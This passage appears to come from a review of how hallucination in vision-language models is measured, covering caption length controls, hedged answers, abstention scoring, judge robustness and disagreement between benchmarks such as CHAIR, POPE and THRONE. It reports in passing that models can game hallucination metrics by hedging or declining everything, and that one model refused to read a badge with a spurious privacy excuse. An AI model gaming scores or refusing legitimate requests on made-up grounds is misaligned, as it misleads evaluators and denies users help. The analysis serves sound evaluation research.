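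Comparing across rows is fairer because the captions are similar in length. With the 64-token limit, the unmodified model writes 50 words and has a CHAIR-s of 28.0%. With the 128-token limit, the modified model writes 44 words and has a CHAIR-s of 21.5%. Most of the gap disappears in this comparison, falling from about 30 points at 128 tokens to 6.5 points. The comparison is still imperfect, because the unmodified model's captions often stop in the middle, while the modified model's are complete.

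In the same table, the modified model's CHAIR-s rises to 23.0% and then falls to 21.5% as the limit increases. If the model always chose the most likely token, a higher limit would only extend the same captions, which would keep their earlier errors, so CHAIR-s could not fall. The runs may therefore have differed in more than the limit.

### Cutting captions to 64 tokens

An evaluator can also let the models write freely and score only the beginning. Wu and colleagues did this for CAS, their method of shifting how much a model relies on the image, on the text and on what it learned in training. These are the CHAIR-s results for four models from 2023, without and with CAS:

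| Model | Whole caption | First 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% → 35.8% | 43.4% → 30.8% |
| Shikra | 61.0% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 32.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% → 38.0% | 30.4% → 28.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6% → 36.0% | 38.6% → 28.2% |

Much of the reduction remains on three of the models. On Qwen-VL, the reduction shrinks from almost 13 points to 2, and CHAIR-i in the first 64 tokens is slightly worse with CAS (9.95%) than without it (9.80%).

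The result on Qwen-VL has two possible explanations. CAS may have made the model stop before it reached the part of a caption where most errors occur, or it may have removed errors from that part while leaving the rest alone. Cutting the captions cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it discards that part. The CHAIR-i and F1 scores for the whole captions imply that coverage stayed at about 67%, which makes the second explanation more likely. On AMBER, however, Qwen-VL's Cover fell from 53.3% to 50.2%, so the model may have lost a little coverage.

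Truncating captions to 64 tokens does not make them all the same length, because shorter captions are unchanged. Even captions of equal length can mention different numbers of objects, depending on their style. In 64 tokens, one model may list the furniture in a room while another describes the light and mood.

### Matching the length

A stricter control compares captions of about the same length. Wu and colleagues tried to match average lengths by changing the prompt. Qwen-VL wrote noticeably shorter captions than the other models when the prompt was "Please describe this image in detail." They removed the word "Please" for that model alone, which brought its average length into line. Even a small change to the prompt can therefore change caption length. However, the models no longer received the same prompt, and equal averages can hide large differences on individual images.

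Captions of similar length can contain different amounts of information. With 35% of mentions rejected, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions under Wang and Lai's method were only 3% shorter but named 15% fewer real objects. Word count alone would therefore greatly understate the loss of content.

Repetition causes a similar problem. If a caption names three objects that are present and one that is absent, CHAIR-i is 25%. Six more mentions of the present objects lower it to 10%, although they add no information. Wu and colleagues found this in real captions. In one, LLaVA-1.5 with PAI described a pair of scissors and then repeated the same sentence about them until the text ended.

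Repeating objects that are in the image can lower a caption's CHAIR-i score. One study measured repetition as the share of six-word sequences in a caption that repeat an earlier one. This share was 0.2% for LLaVA-1.5 alone and 2.7% with PAI, which had the lowest CHAIR-i of the ten versions compared. Counting each object once per image removes the advantage of repetition.

### Reporting coverage

Reporting coverage alongside the error rate takes little extra work, since the same program and labels can produce both, but not every paper does it. Peng and colleagues report that their training method reduces hallucinations on AMBER by about 65%, but their main comparison lists AMBER's three error scores without Cover, its coverage score. The method causes little or no loss on their tests of general ability. However, those tests mostly consist of questions, and a model can answer questions well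 and still write sparse descriptions.

Coverage does not measure anything the labels leave out, and it would not fall if a method made descriptions vaguer but kept the object names. It may also matter whether a method lowered coverage in every caption or left a few captions almost empty, and an average does not distinguish between the two.

### Curves of error against coverage

Comparing two methods' error rates and coverage at a single setting often doesn't show which is better. If one has fewer errors and the other has better coverage, either could be the better method at a different setting. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by running each method at several strengths and plotting error rate against coverage. If one method has fewer errors at every level of coverage, it is better on these two measures, however the reader weights them.

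Yue and colleagues plotted hallucinations against coverage for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They included two baselines that only shorten captions, one by keeping just the first part of each caption and the other by adjusting the score of the end marker so that the model stopped sooner. Both baselines reduced hallucinations but also reduced coverage. The trained models had fewer hallucinations than either baseline for a given loss of coverage. This is stronger evidence than the lower CHAIR-s alone, because a method that merely shortens captions should do no better than these baselines. Evaluations of new methods could easily include a baseline of this kind, since cutting captions at different points requires no training and no new output from the model.

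If the curves cross, the choice again depends on how the reader weighs the two measures. Errors in the object labels also affect the curves, and the settings on one curve may not correspond to those on another. A full curve requires several times as many runs as a single setting, which is one reason many papers publish only one.

### Omissions that matter to the reader

All these controls treat every missing object the same. In the kitchen scene, a description that leaves out a cup has the same coverage as one that leaves out the cat, because each omits one category of object. A person about to walk through the room may care much more about the cat, while someone checking whether the table is laid may care more about the cup.

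An evaluator could reflect this by weighting objects individually. COCO has several human captions for each image, so objects that more people mention could get more weight. That would measure what sighted people find worth saying about a photograph, which may not be what a blind reader or an insurance assessor needs. Sandhu and colleagues say the most important control missing from their study is a length-matched comparison with human ratings of quality. Such a comparison would be more useful if the raters had to complete a task using the description, because the task determines which omissions matter.

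## Hedged statements and refusals

The kitchen description ends with "There may be a dog underneath", but the animal under the table is a cat. The mistake is more serious if the cat is easy to see. The hedge signals real uncertainty when the cat is half hidden in shadow, but it hardly excuses the mistake when the cat is in plain view.

CHAIR ignores the difference and counts the dog as a hallucination, exactly as it would for "There is a dog underneath."

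A yes/no test has no category for hedged answers. Suppose an image shows a cat but no dog, and the model replies "There may be" when asked about each animal. A program that treats every reply without a "yes" as a "no" marks the reply about the dog as correct and the reply about the cat as wrong, although both replies were equally uncertain.

Whether a judge model counts a hedged guess as a hallucination depends on its rubric. MMHal-Bench's definition of hallucination doesn't specify whether it includes saying there might be a dog when the image shows none. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) specify how to treat such guesses in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. Their judge rates answers about things the image does not show from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate invention). A tentative guess such as "maybe it says John" gets a 3, and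 a confident one gets at least a 4. The hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between them because it counts every answer rated 3 or higher as hallucinated.

### Rewards for evasion

A metric that accepts any statement marked as uncertain is easy to exploit. It would count no hallucinations in "There may be a dog and a knife", even if the image shows neither, so a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by adding "may" to every statement.

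Refusals can be rewarded in the same way. If the judge follows MMHal-Bench's scale, a model that declines all 96 questions gets an average rating of 3 out of 6 and a hallucination rate of 0%. In *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the questions and did worse on both measures. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) still uses this scale, with GPT-4o as the judge. HQH's main rate would count all of these refusals as errors.

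### The cost of a wrong answer

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering with 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, while declining earns 0. Even at 5% confidence, answering earns more on average than declining, so under this rule a model should always guess.

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and declining is better. For confidence p and cost c, the expected score is

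p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

For yes/no questions, the penalty for a wrong answer must be above 1. A model that picks the likelier of two answers is always at least 50% confident, so with a penalty of 1 or less, it never gains by declining to answer.

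Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied this kind of scoring to questions about photographs, partly because people with visual impairments often cannot check an answer themselves. They measured the share of questions a model answers and its error rate on those questions. The best models of the time were more than 70% accurate when they had to answer everything. When the researchers used the models' own probabilities to decide which questions to decline, the models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a 1% error rate. For one model, adding a separately trained component that predicted whether an answer was correct raised that share from 6.8% to 15.6%.

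Effective Reliability is a combined score that gives the usual accuracy credit for an answer that is at least partly correct, subtracts a penalty, c, for one that is entirely wrong, and gives 0 for declining. The published results use c values of 1, 10 and 100. If a model declines exactly the questions it would have got wrong, its score equals its ordinary accuracy, which is the upper limit for comparison.

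Whitehead and colleagues adjusted the confidence cut-off to each cost themselves, using separate questions. A model that follows written instructions can instead be told the cost, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed. They argue that language models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. (Their paper gives a cost of 2 as the match for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

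A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on 4,326 factual questions without images. Each model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the answers inconsistent. The table shows the results without and with this method. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores.

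| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The method lowers the accuracy of all four models but improves their scores when the penalty is 1. Readers can calculate the score for other penalties from the counts. With a penalty of 3, for example, the method raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from −0.13 to 0.34.

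Kalai and colleagues also repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question. The same arithmetic applies to questions about images, but the size of the effect may differ.

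### Judges and hedged answers

These scores also require a judge to recognise a correct answer when it is hedged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with text questions by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had marked as right or wrong, leaving the facts unchanged. Five judge models then graded each answer against a reference. The table shows how often four of them agreed with the human verdict on answers written by GPT-4.

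| Judge | Correct answers: plain | Correct answers: hedged | Wrong answers: plain | Wrong answers: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |

GPT-4o rejected many more correct answers when they were hedged, and also rejected more wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of both when they were hedged. Switching between the two could therefore change how a cautious model ranks against a confident one. Human graders were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%), though they graded only 100 of each.

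Hedging mattered even more when a judge chose between two models' answers. Llama-3-70B preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them.

If a hedged answer deserves less credit because it is less useful, the rubric should specify how much less, so that the deduction does not depend on the choice of judge. All the judges in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and none received an image.

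### Refusals that look like statements

Refusals are also easy to misclassify. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that look up passages in scientific papers and answer questions about the text, tables and images. A program compared each answer with a small set of labelled examples and gave it the label of the most similar one, either "statement" or "abstention". Any answer labelled "statement" that was not fully correct counted as a hallucination.

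A reviewer who checked 48 of the results found that the program did not recognise "the provided excerpt does not contain" as an abstention. The phrase occurred twice among the 18 answers from text-only systems. Both times, the system had correctly reported that it lacked the information, but the program recorded a hallucination. Hildebrand and colleagues have since extended the set of examples, but a new model may decline in words that no example covers. Reading a sample of the supposed hallucinations is an easy way to find such cases.

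### Questions the image cannot answer

To test whether a model declines when it should, evaluators need questions that cannot be answered from the image. UNK-VQA makes them by changing ordinary questions, for example by replacing a noun, or by pairing a question with the wrong scene. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a multiple-choice version in which one option is "Unanswerable". MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable variant, such as one whose correct option is missing. Its dual accuracy gives credit only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and declines the other, so a model that declines every question scores zero.

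*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises tests that offer "unanswerable" as an option, because they do not show whether a model would decline to answer without that option. Edits to an image can also reveal that a question is unanswerable. TUBench, for instance, makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a simple classifier could identify these cases with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. The paper's own benchmark, VAD-R, therefore uses unedited photographs.

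Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, avoid both problems with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In one version, the video shows how the scene ends. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early to predict it, or the question itself has no answer. The models reply in their own words, and three judge models vote on whether each reply is correct or an abstention. The benchmark's main score is

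accuracy on answerable questions × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined)

with a minimum of zero for the part in brackets. A model that always declines or never declines scores zero. The table shows four of the 16 models, without and with an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. Accuracy is for the version without the instruction.

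| Model | Accuracy | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.29 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.20 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.13 → 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.16 → 0.22 |

Without the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best score of all 16 models, although it is less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so two papers with different prompts could rank these models differently. The instruction also led Gemma 4 E4B to decline a quarter of the questions it could have answered. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown this.

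The typical model declined unanswerable questions about four times as often when the question itself was faulty as when the visual evidence was missing. GPT-5 Pro declined 0.4% of the time when the video stopped too early, and 24% of the time when a question about the same kind of scene contained a false premise. A benchmark made mostly of faulty questions may therefore overstate how well a model recognises that visual evidence is missing.

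Correcting a flawed input or asking for clarification can be more helpful than refusing. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed inputs, such as damaged images or text that contradicts the picture. It recorded whether a model pointed out the flaw and whether the model then corrected it, asked for clarification or refused. On average, the models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases. The judges counted a silent correction as a miss, so some models may have noticed more flaws than they mentioned. The figure also covers only flawed inputs, so a model that objected to everything would score well.

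### Pressure to answer

Ghost-100, a test by Jiang and colleagues, measures how the tone of a prompt affects refusals. It contains 800 generated images in which the requested thing is missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock without a legible time. Each image comes with five increasingly forceful prompts. A response counts as hallucinated only if it commits to the missing content, for example by giving a name or a time, or by answering "present" for an absent object. Reading out other words that are on the badge does not count.

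Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 21% of its responses under the mildest prompt and 38% under the most forceful one. DeepSeek-VL-7B's rate rose from 39% to 64%, while InternVL2.5-8B's stayed at about 14% at every level. Gemma-4-E4B-IT's rate rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level of forcefulness, then fell to 0.1% at the highest. A rate measured with one polite prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to an insistent user.

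Jiang and colleagues say that only tone varies between their prompts, but the published prompts also change the task. For a badge, the mildest prompt is a question about whether the name is clearly visible, which the model can answer with "No", while the others are instructions to transcribe the name. For missing objects, the stronger prompts include an instruction to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain. A "present" answer that follows this instruction is weaker evidence of hallucination than an unprompted claim would be. The main results also include 83 images, out of 800, that failed an automated check of whether the requested thing was really missing or unreadable.

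Ghost-100 has no answerable questions, so a model that always refuses gets a perfect rate. The reason for a refusal also does not affect the result. One model, ordered to read an illegible badge, replied that it should not disclose the name for privacy reasons. The response passes because it invents no name, but it implies that the name is legible. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) explains that MoHoBench, a set of unanswerable visual questions with free-form answers, addresses this by also grading whether the reason for a refusal makes sense.

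### Separate counts and stated confidence

A fair report gives separate counts of correct, wrong, hedged and declined answers, for both answerable and unanswerable questions, and states whether the prompt allowed the model to decline. Readers can then apply penalties that suit their purpose. Hedged answers should also be divided into right and wrong, because "there may be a cat" and "there may be a dog" are equally cautious even when only one of the animals is in the image. Among the multimodal benchmarks described here, TRAPSBench comes closest. It reports separate rates for correct answers, justified refusals and unjustified refusals, but has no category for hedged answers.

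The report should also check calibration, meaning whether stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. In an example from Ghost-100, a model received five different prompts about a microphone that was not in the image. It answered "absent" three times and "present" twice, each time with a stated confidence of 95%. This example illustrates poor calibration but doesn't measure how common it is, because it covers only one image and two of the prompts encouraged the answer "present".

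Models rarely attach percentages to their descriptions, but evaluators can check whether claims with verbal hedges are less accurate than plain ones. Suppose a model makes 80 plain claims, of which 76 are true, and 20 claims with "may" or "possibly", of which 10 are true. The plain claims are 95% accurate and the hedged ones 50%, so readers can use the hedges to decide which claims to doubt. If 19 of the 20 hedged claims were true, both groups would be 95% accurate and the hedges would not help readers decide.

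Kalai and colleagues suggest asking a model the same questions several times, each time telling it to answer only if its confidence is above a given threshold, such as 50%, 75% or 90%. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage or hedge its answers. If it follows the instruction and judges its own accuracy well, it will decline more questions as the threshold rises, and at the 75% threshold, for example, at least 75% of the answers it gives will be correct.

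## When benchmarks disagree about the same model

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none, but correctly answered "No" when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" In an opposite example from *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, but wrongly answered "Yes" when asked whether there was one. A caption score would catch only the clock error, and a yes/no test would catch only the traffic light error. If such cases are common, a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

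### How THRONE scores descriptions

THRONE is a benchmark for free descriptions. Kaul and colleagues built it because they suspected that errors in descriptions ("Type I") and errors in answers to specific questions ("Type II") do not rise and fall together. The procedure has five steps:

1. The tested model receives "Describe this image in detail." for each of 5,000 COCO images.
2. A language model reads the description, without the image, and answers whether each of COCO's 80 categories is in the picture.
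3. Three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open language model, each answer three wordings of that question, which gives nine answers per category.
4. The program keeps a result only if all nine answers agree. For most models, it discards less than 4% of the results.
5. It compares the rest with COCO's labels, averages precision and coverage over the categories, and combines them into an F-score with β = 0.5. Precision therefore has four times the weight of coverage.

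Because the judges are open models, nobody can withdraw or change them, as happened to the original judge of MMHal-Bench. They can also distinguish what a description asserts from what it only alludes to. One description in the paper calls a fruit display inviting for shoppers. CHAIR counts "shoppers" as a hallucinated person, but FLAN-T5 correctly judges that the description doesn't say any shoppers are in the picture.

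Kaul and colleagues checked 165 descriptions by hand to compare CHAIR and THRONE. The two methods agreed on 70% of all descriptions, and 2.5% of the judgements checked in that group were wrong. Where the methods disagreed, 23.3% of CHAIR's judgements were wrong and 8.0% of THRONE's. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall error rate of 8.8% for CHAIR and 4.3% for THRONE. Many of THRONE's errors come from COCO's definitions, such as counting a computer monitor as a television.

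### Results for 11 models

The study covered 11 open models with about 7 billion parameters each, all from 2023 or early 2024. The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 11 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. A coefficient of 0.2 does not support the abstract's claim that the two kinds of error are "often anti-correlated".

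Kaul and colleagues also compared three older models with their successors. The successors generally did better on POPE but slightly or much worse on THRONE. They ran THRONE on a second image set as well, Objects365, which has more object categories and which the tested models had not trained on:

| Older → newer model | THRONE on COCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter-v2 → Adapter-v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
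| MiniGPT-4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 → LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Two of the three declines on COCO are tiny, and none of them appears on Objects365, so the results are weak evidence that newer models describe images worse. They are still good evidence that a higher POPE score does not guarantee better descriptions.

The COCO and Objects365 versions of THRONE do not fully agree either. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between them after excluding one model as an outlier. The correlation calculated from the published scores for all 11 models is 0.70, mainly because LLaVA-1.5 ranks ninth on COCO and second on Objects365.

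POPE tests only a few object categories per image, so Kaul and colleagues made POPE-C, which tests all 80. LLaVA-1.5's F1 fell from 86.1% on POPE to 69.7% on POPE-C, and they conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. Much of such a drop can come from the larger share of absent objects, even if the model's error rate on them stays the same. Suppose an image contains 3 of the 80 objects, and a model answers "yes" for all 3 and for 3 of the 77 absent ones. Its precision is 50%. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, the same 4% error rate on absent objects would give a precision of 96%.

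POPE-C is still a fairer comparison with THRONE because both use the same images, categories and labels. Their rank correlation was only 0.4, and the choice of images cannot explain this disagreement.

### Models that deny their own hallucinations

One likely cause is that describing an image and checking it for a named object are partly different abilities. Wang and Lai tested this by taking the objects in a model's captions and asking the same model about each one separately, showing it the image but not the caption. These are the shares of hallucinated objects that the models then denied:

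| | COCO | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 62% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 62% | 44% |

The models tested denied only between 1% and 9% of the real objects in their captions, so a general tendency to answer "no" can't explain these figures. The result also fits Li and colleagues' finding that MiniGPT-4 confirmed nearly all the objects in its own captions. Most objects in a caption are real, so a model can confirm nearly all the objects and still deny many of the hallucinated ones.

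The part of a caption that a model has already written may lead it to add a plausible object. Wang and Lai examined this by repeating the questions with the caption included up to the object in question. The share of hallucinations that the models confirmed rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, but only 14% to 24% of the earlier denials changed to "yes". The preceding text seems to explain a small part of the gap, although Wang and Lai did not test its effect while the models were writing captions.

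Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model about every object that CHAIR had flagged in its captions of 500 COCO images, then deleted the ones it denied. This lowered CHAIR-s by 13 points, to 36.0%, and CHAIR-i by 5 points, to 9.3%. The drop in CHAIR-i implies that the model denied roughly 40% of its hallucinated mentions. The procedure overstates how well the model could correct itself unaided, because the researchers asked only about objects already flagged as false and so could not delete a real object by mistake.

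Some apparent contradictions come from CHAIR's matching errors. If CHAIR counts a "vessel sink" as a boat, the model is right to say that there is no boat. Wang and Lai found many such errors in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, so its 62% rate on COCO may be too high. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the same rate with far fewer obvious errors, so matching errors probably do not explain the whole gap.

### Reordering by labels and scripts

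A simpler explanation for disagreement is that faulty or incomplete scoring changes how models rank. Correcting POPE's labels moved one model from first place to tenth. The choice of categories had a similar effect in Kaul and colleagues' results. They scored the same descriptions from 11 models twice, once on all 80 categories and once on a POPE-style sample of them. The sample raised the F-score by an average of 10.9 points, and the rank correlation between the two versions, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.80.

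Wang and Lai's results allow the same check on newer models. "Corrected" means their rules have removed miscounts such as "orange" used as a colour. Hal is AMBER's measure of the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Corrected CHAIR-s | Corrected CHAIR-i | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 34.4% | 7.6% | 26.6% | 6.1% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 50.0% | 14.0% | 49.4% | 13.7% | 36.0% |
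| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 57.8% | 9.5% | 46.0% | 7.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 58.0% | 11.0% | 46.4% | 8.6% | 70.5% |

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The official CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i scores come from the same program and the same captions, but they rank the models differently. From best to worst, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on CHAIR-s and 1, 4, 2, 3 on CHAIR-i. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. After the correction, the two rankings are identical and ρ is 1.

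Agreement can be misleading too. The official CHAIR-s and AMBER's Hal put the four models in the same order, but after the correction to CHAIR-s, their correlation falls to 0.4. Part of the original agreement may come from shared flaws, since AMBER's program may also mistake colours for fruit and both scores tend to rise with caption length. These comparisons cover only four models, which can appear in just 24 orders, and the corrected CHAIR-s scores of Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by just 0.4 points.

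Unreliable tests also limit how well any two benchmarks can agree. If the random errors of two tests are independent, the highest correlation to expect between them is

√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the rewording tests by Yan and colleagues, reliability was 0.53 for AMBER's captions and 0.99 for HQH. If those figures hold, the expected correlation between the two would be at most about 0.72, even if both measured the same ability.

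### One method on several benchmarks

Papers on reducing hallucination often test one method on several benchmarks, which holds the underlying model constant. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, and Zheng and colleagues, in their study of long responses, both include Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) as a comparison:

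| Model and test | Source | Without VCD | With VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy on COCO | Yin, Chen and colleagues | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-s | Yin, Chen and colleagues | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-s | Zheng and colleagues | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, AMBER Hal | Zheng and colleagues | 47.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, AMBER Hal | Zheng and colleagues | 50.3% | 53.2% |
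| Janus Pro 7B, AMBER Hal | Zheng and colleagues | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The gain on POPE may partly come from the model answering "yes" more often. That tendency can't explain why VCD lowers LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by almost 10 points on AMBER but barely changes it on COCO, since both tests use free-form descriptions. The gap could come from differences in the images, prompts or object lists. VCD also makes Qwen2-VL worse on the test where it helps LLaVA-1.5, so a result for one model may not carry over to another.

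Some methods cannot affect yes/no scores. Wang and Lai's method, for example, intervenes only when a model names an object. At its strongest setting, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s by more than 90% but left all 8,910 of the model's POPE answers unchanged. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a POPE answer is only one token long, which is a problem for methods that rely on a signal built up over several tokens.

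To reduce hallucinations, Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA models to list present and absent objects before answering, and the gains also differed between benchmarks. When the training used object labels from two datasets, LLaVA-1.5's THRONE score rose from 66.8 to 84.1, but its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1% to 86.7%. LLaVA-1.3 gained more on POPE (73.0% to 82.8%) than on THRONE (76.5 to 81.5).

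Benchmarks sometimes agree. Yin, Chen and colleagues report both POPE and CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5 without mitigation and with five different methods. The rank correlation between CHAIR-s and POPE is 0.75 using POPE's F1 score and 0.90 using its accuracy. These figures come from only six versions of one 2023 model, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that do well on both tests, so agreement across unrelated models could be much lower. Benchmarks can also agree that a method does harm. LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse on both POPE and AMBER after Chen and colleagues trained it on descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B.

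### Which tests researchers report

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, notes that no single measure of faithfulness has become standard. It says that researchers usually report CHAIR, POPE and some task-specific tests alongside ordinary accuracy or CIDEr.

Recent papers use more than one benchmark. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses POPE and AMBER on seven open models, including three sizes of Qwen3-VL. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports CHAIR, POPE and AMBER, and marks some of its CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) uses the same three benchmarks and adds the average number of words per AMBER description, so readers can see whether a lower error rate coincides with shorter text.

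These are studies of open models, mostly by researchers proposing or examining a method. They don't show which hallucination tests the developers of the leading commercial models publish or have dropped. A buyer comparing those models should look for the test's name and version in each developer's documentation, because two figures labelled "hallucination rate" may come from unrelated procedures.

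### Reading a disagreement

LLaVA-1.5 is 13 points ahead of LLaVA-1.3 on POPE but almost 10 points behind it on THRONE. Before concluding from such a disagreement that two tests measure different abilities, a reader should check the labels, the prompt, the length of the answers and any bias towards "yes" or "no".

The labels probably don't explain the disagreement, since both tests use COCO's annotations, and correcting POPE's answer key usually changes F1 by only a few points. Both models received the same instruction to describe the image, and their descriptions have similar median lengths (532 characters for LLaVA-1.3 and 509 for LLaVA-1.5).

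Answer bias explains much more. LLaVA-1.3's precision of 58% and recall of 98% on POPE imply that it answered "yes" to about 85% of the questions, compared with 55% for LLaVA-1.5. Its low POPE score therefore reflects a strong tendency to answer "yes", which has no direct equivalent when a model writes a description. After the training in listing objects, it answered "yes" to about 50% of the questions, which probably accounts for much of its gain on POPE.

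LLaVA-1.5's poor result on THRONE disappears on Objects365, so it may have more to do with COCO's images or categories than with a general weakness in describing images. Kaul and colleagues also trained their own copy of LLaVA-1.3 from the official code, and another copy might have scored differently.

If the benchmarks still disagree after these checks, the most direct follow-up is to give the model both tasks on the same images. The evaluator lists the objects the model mentions in its descriptions, asks the model about each one separately, and has a person check the contradictions against the image. If the model describes an object that isn't there but correctly denies it when asked, that points to a problem in how it writes. An object it gets wrong both times is more likely one it failed to recognize correctly.

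## Checking a metric against human raters

When automated scores disagree, researchers usually compare them with human judgements to decide which to trust. They often report the result as one figure, such as 95% agreement or a correlation of 0.8.

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews studies that compare metrics for generated text with human judgements. The studies differ in their tasks, their statistics and the quality of their human judgements, so their agreement figures are hard to compare. To interpret a figure, a reader needs to know what the raters did and how the researchers calculated agreement.

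### What raters are asked

Suppose three people rate the kitchen description with different instructions. The first is asked whether it contains any error, and answers "yes". The second is asked to mark every error, and marks the knife and the woman's position. The third is asked to score it from 1 to 5 by preference, and might give it a 4 because it reads well. The instructions also determine whether raters mark the possible dog. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* instructed its raters not to mark expressions of uncertainty, so they would have left the dog unmarked.

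A metric can agree fully with human raters only if both cover the same kinds of error. CHAIR checks only which objects a caption mentions, so even if it counts every object correctly, it cannot fully match raters who also mark wrong positions.

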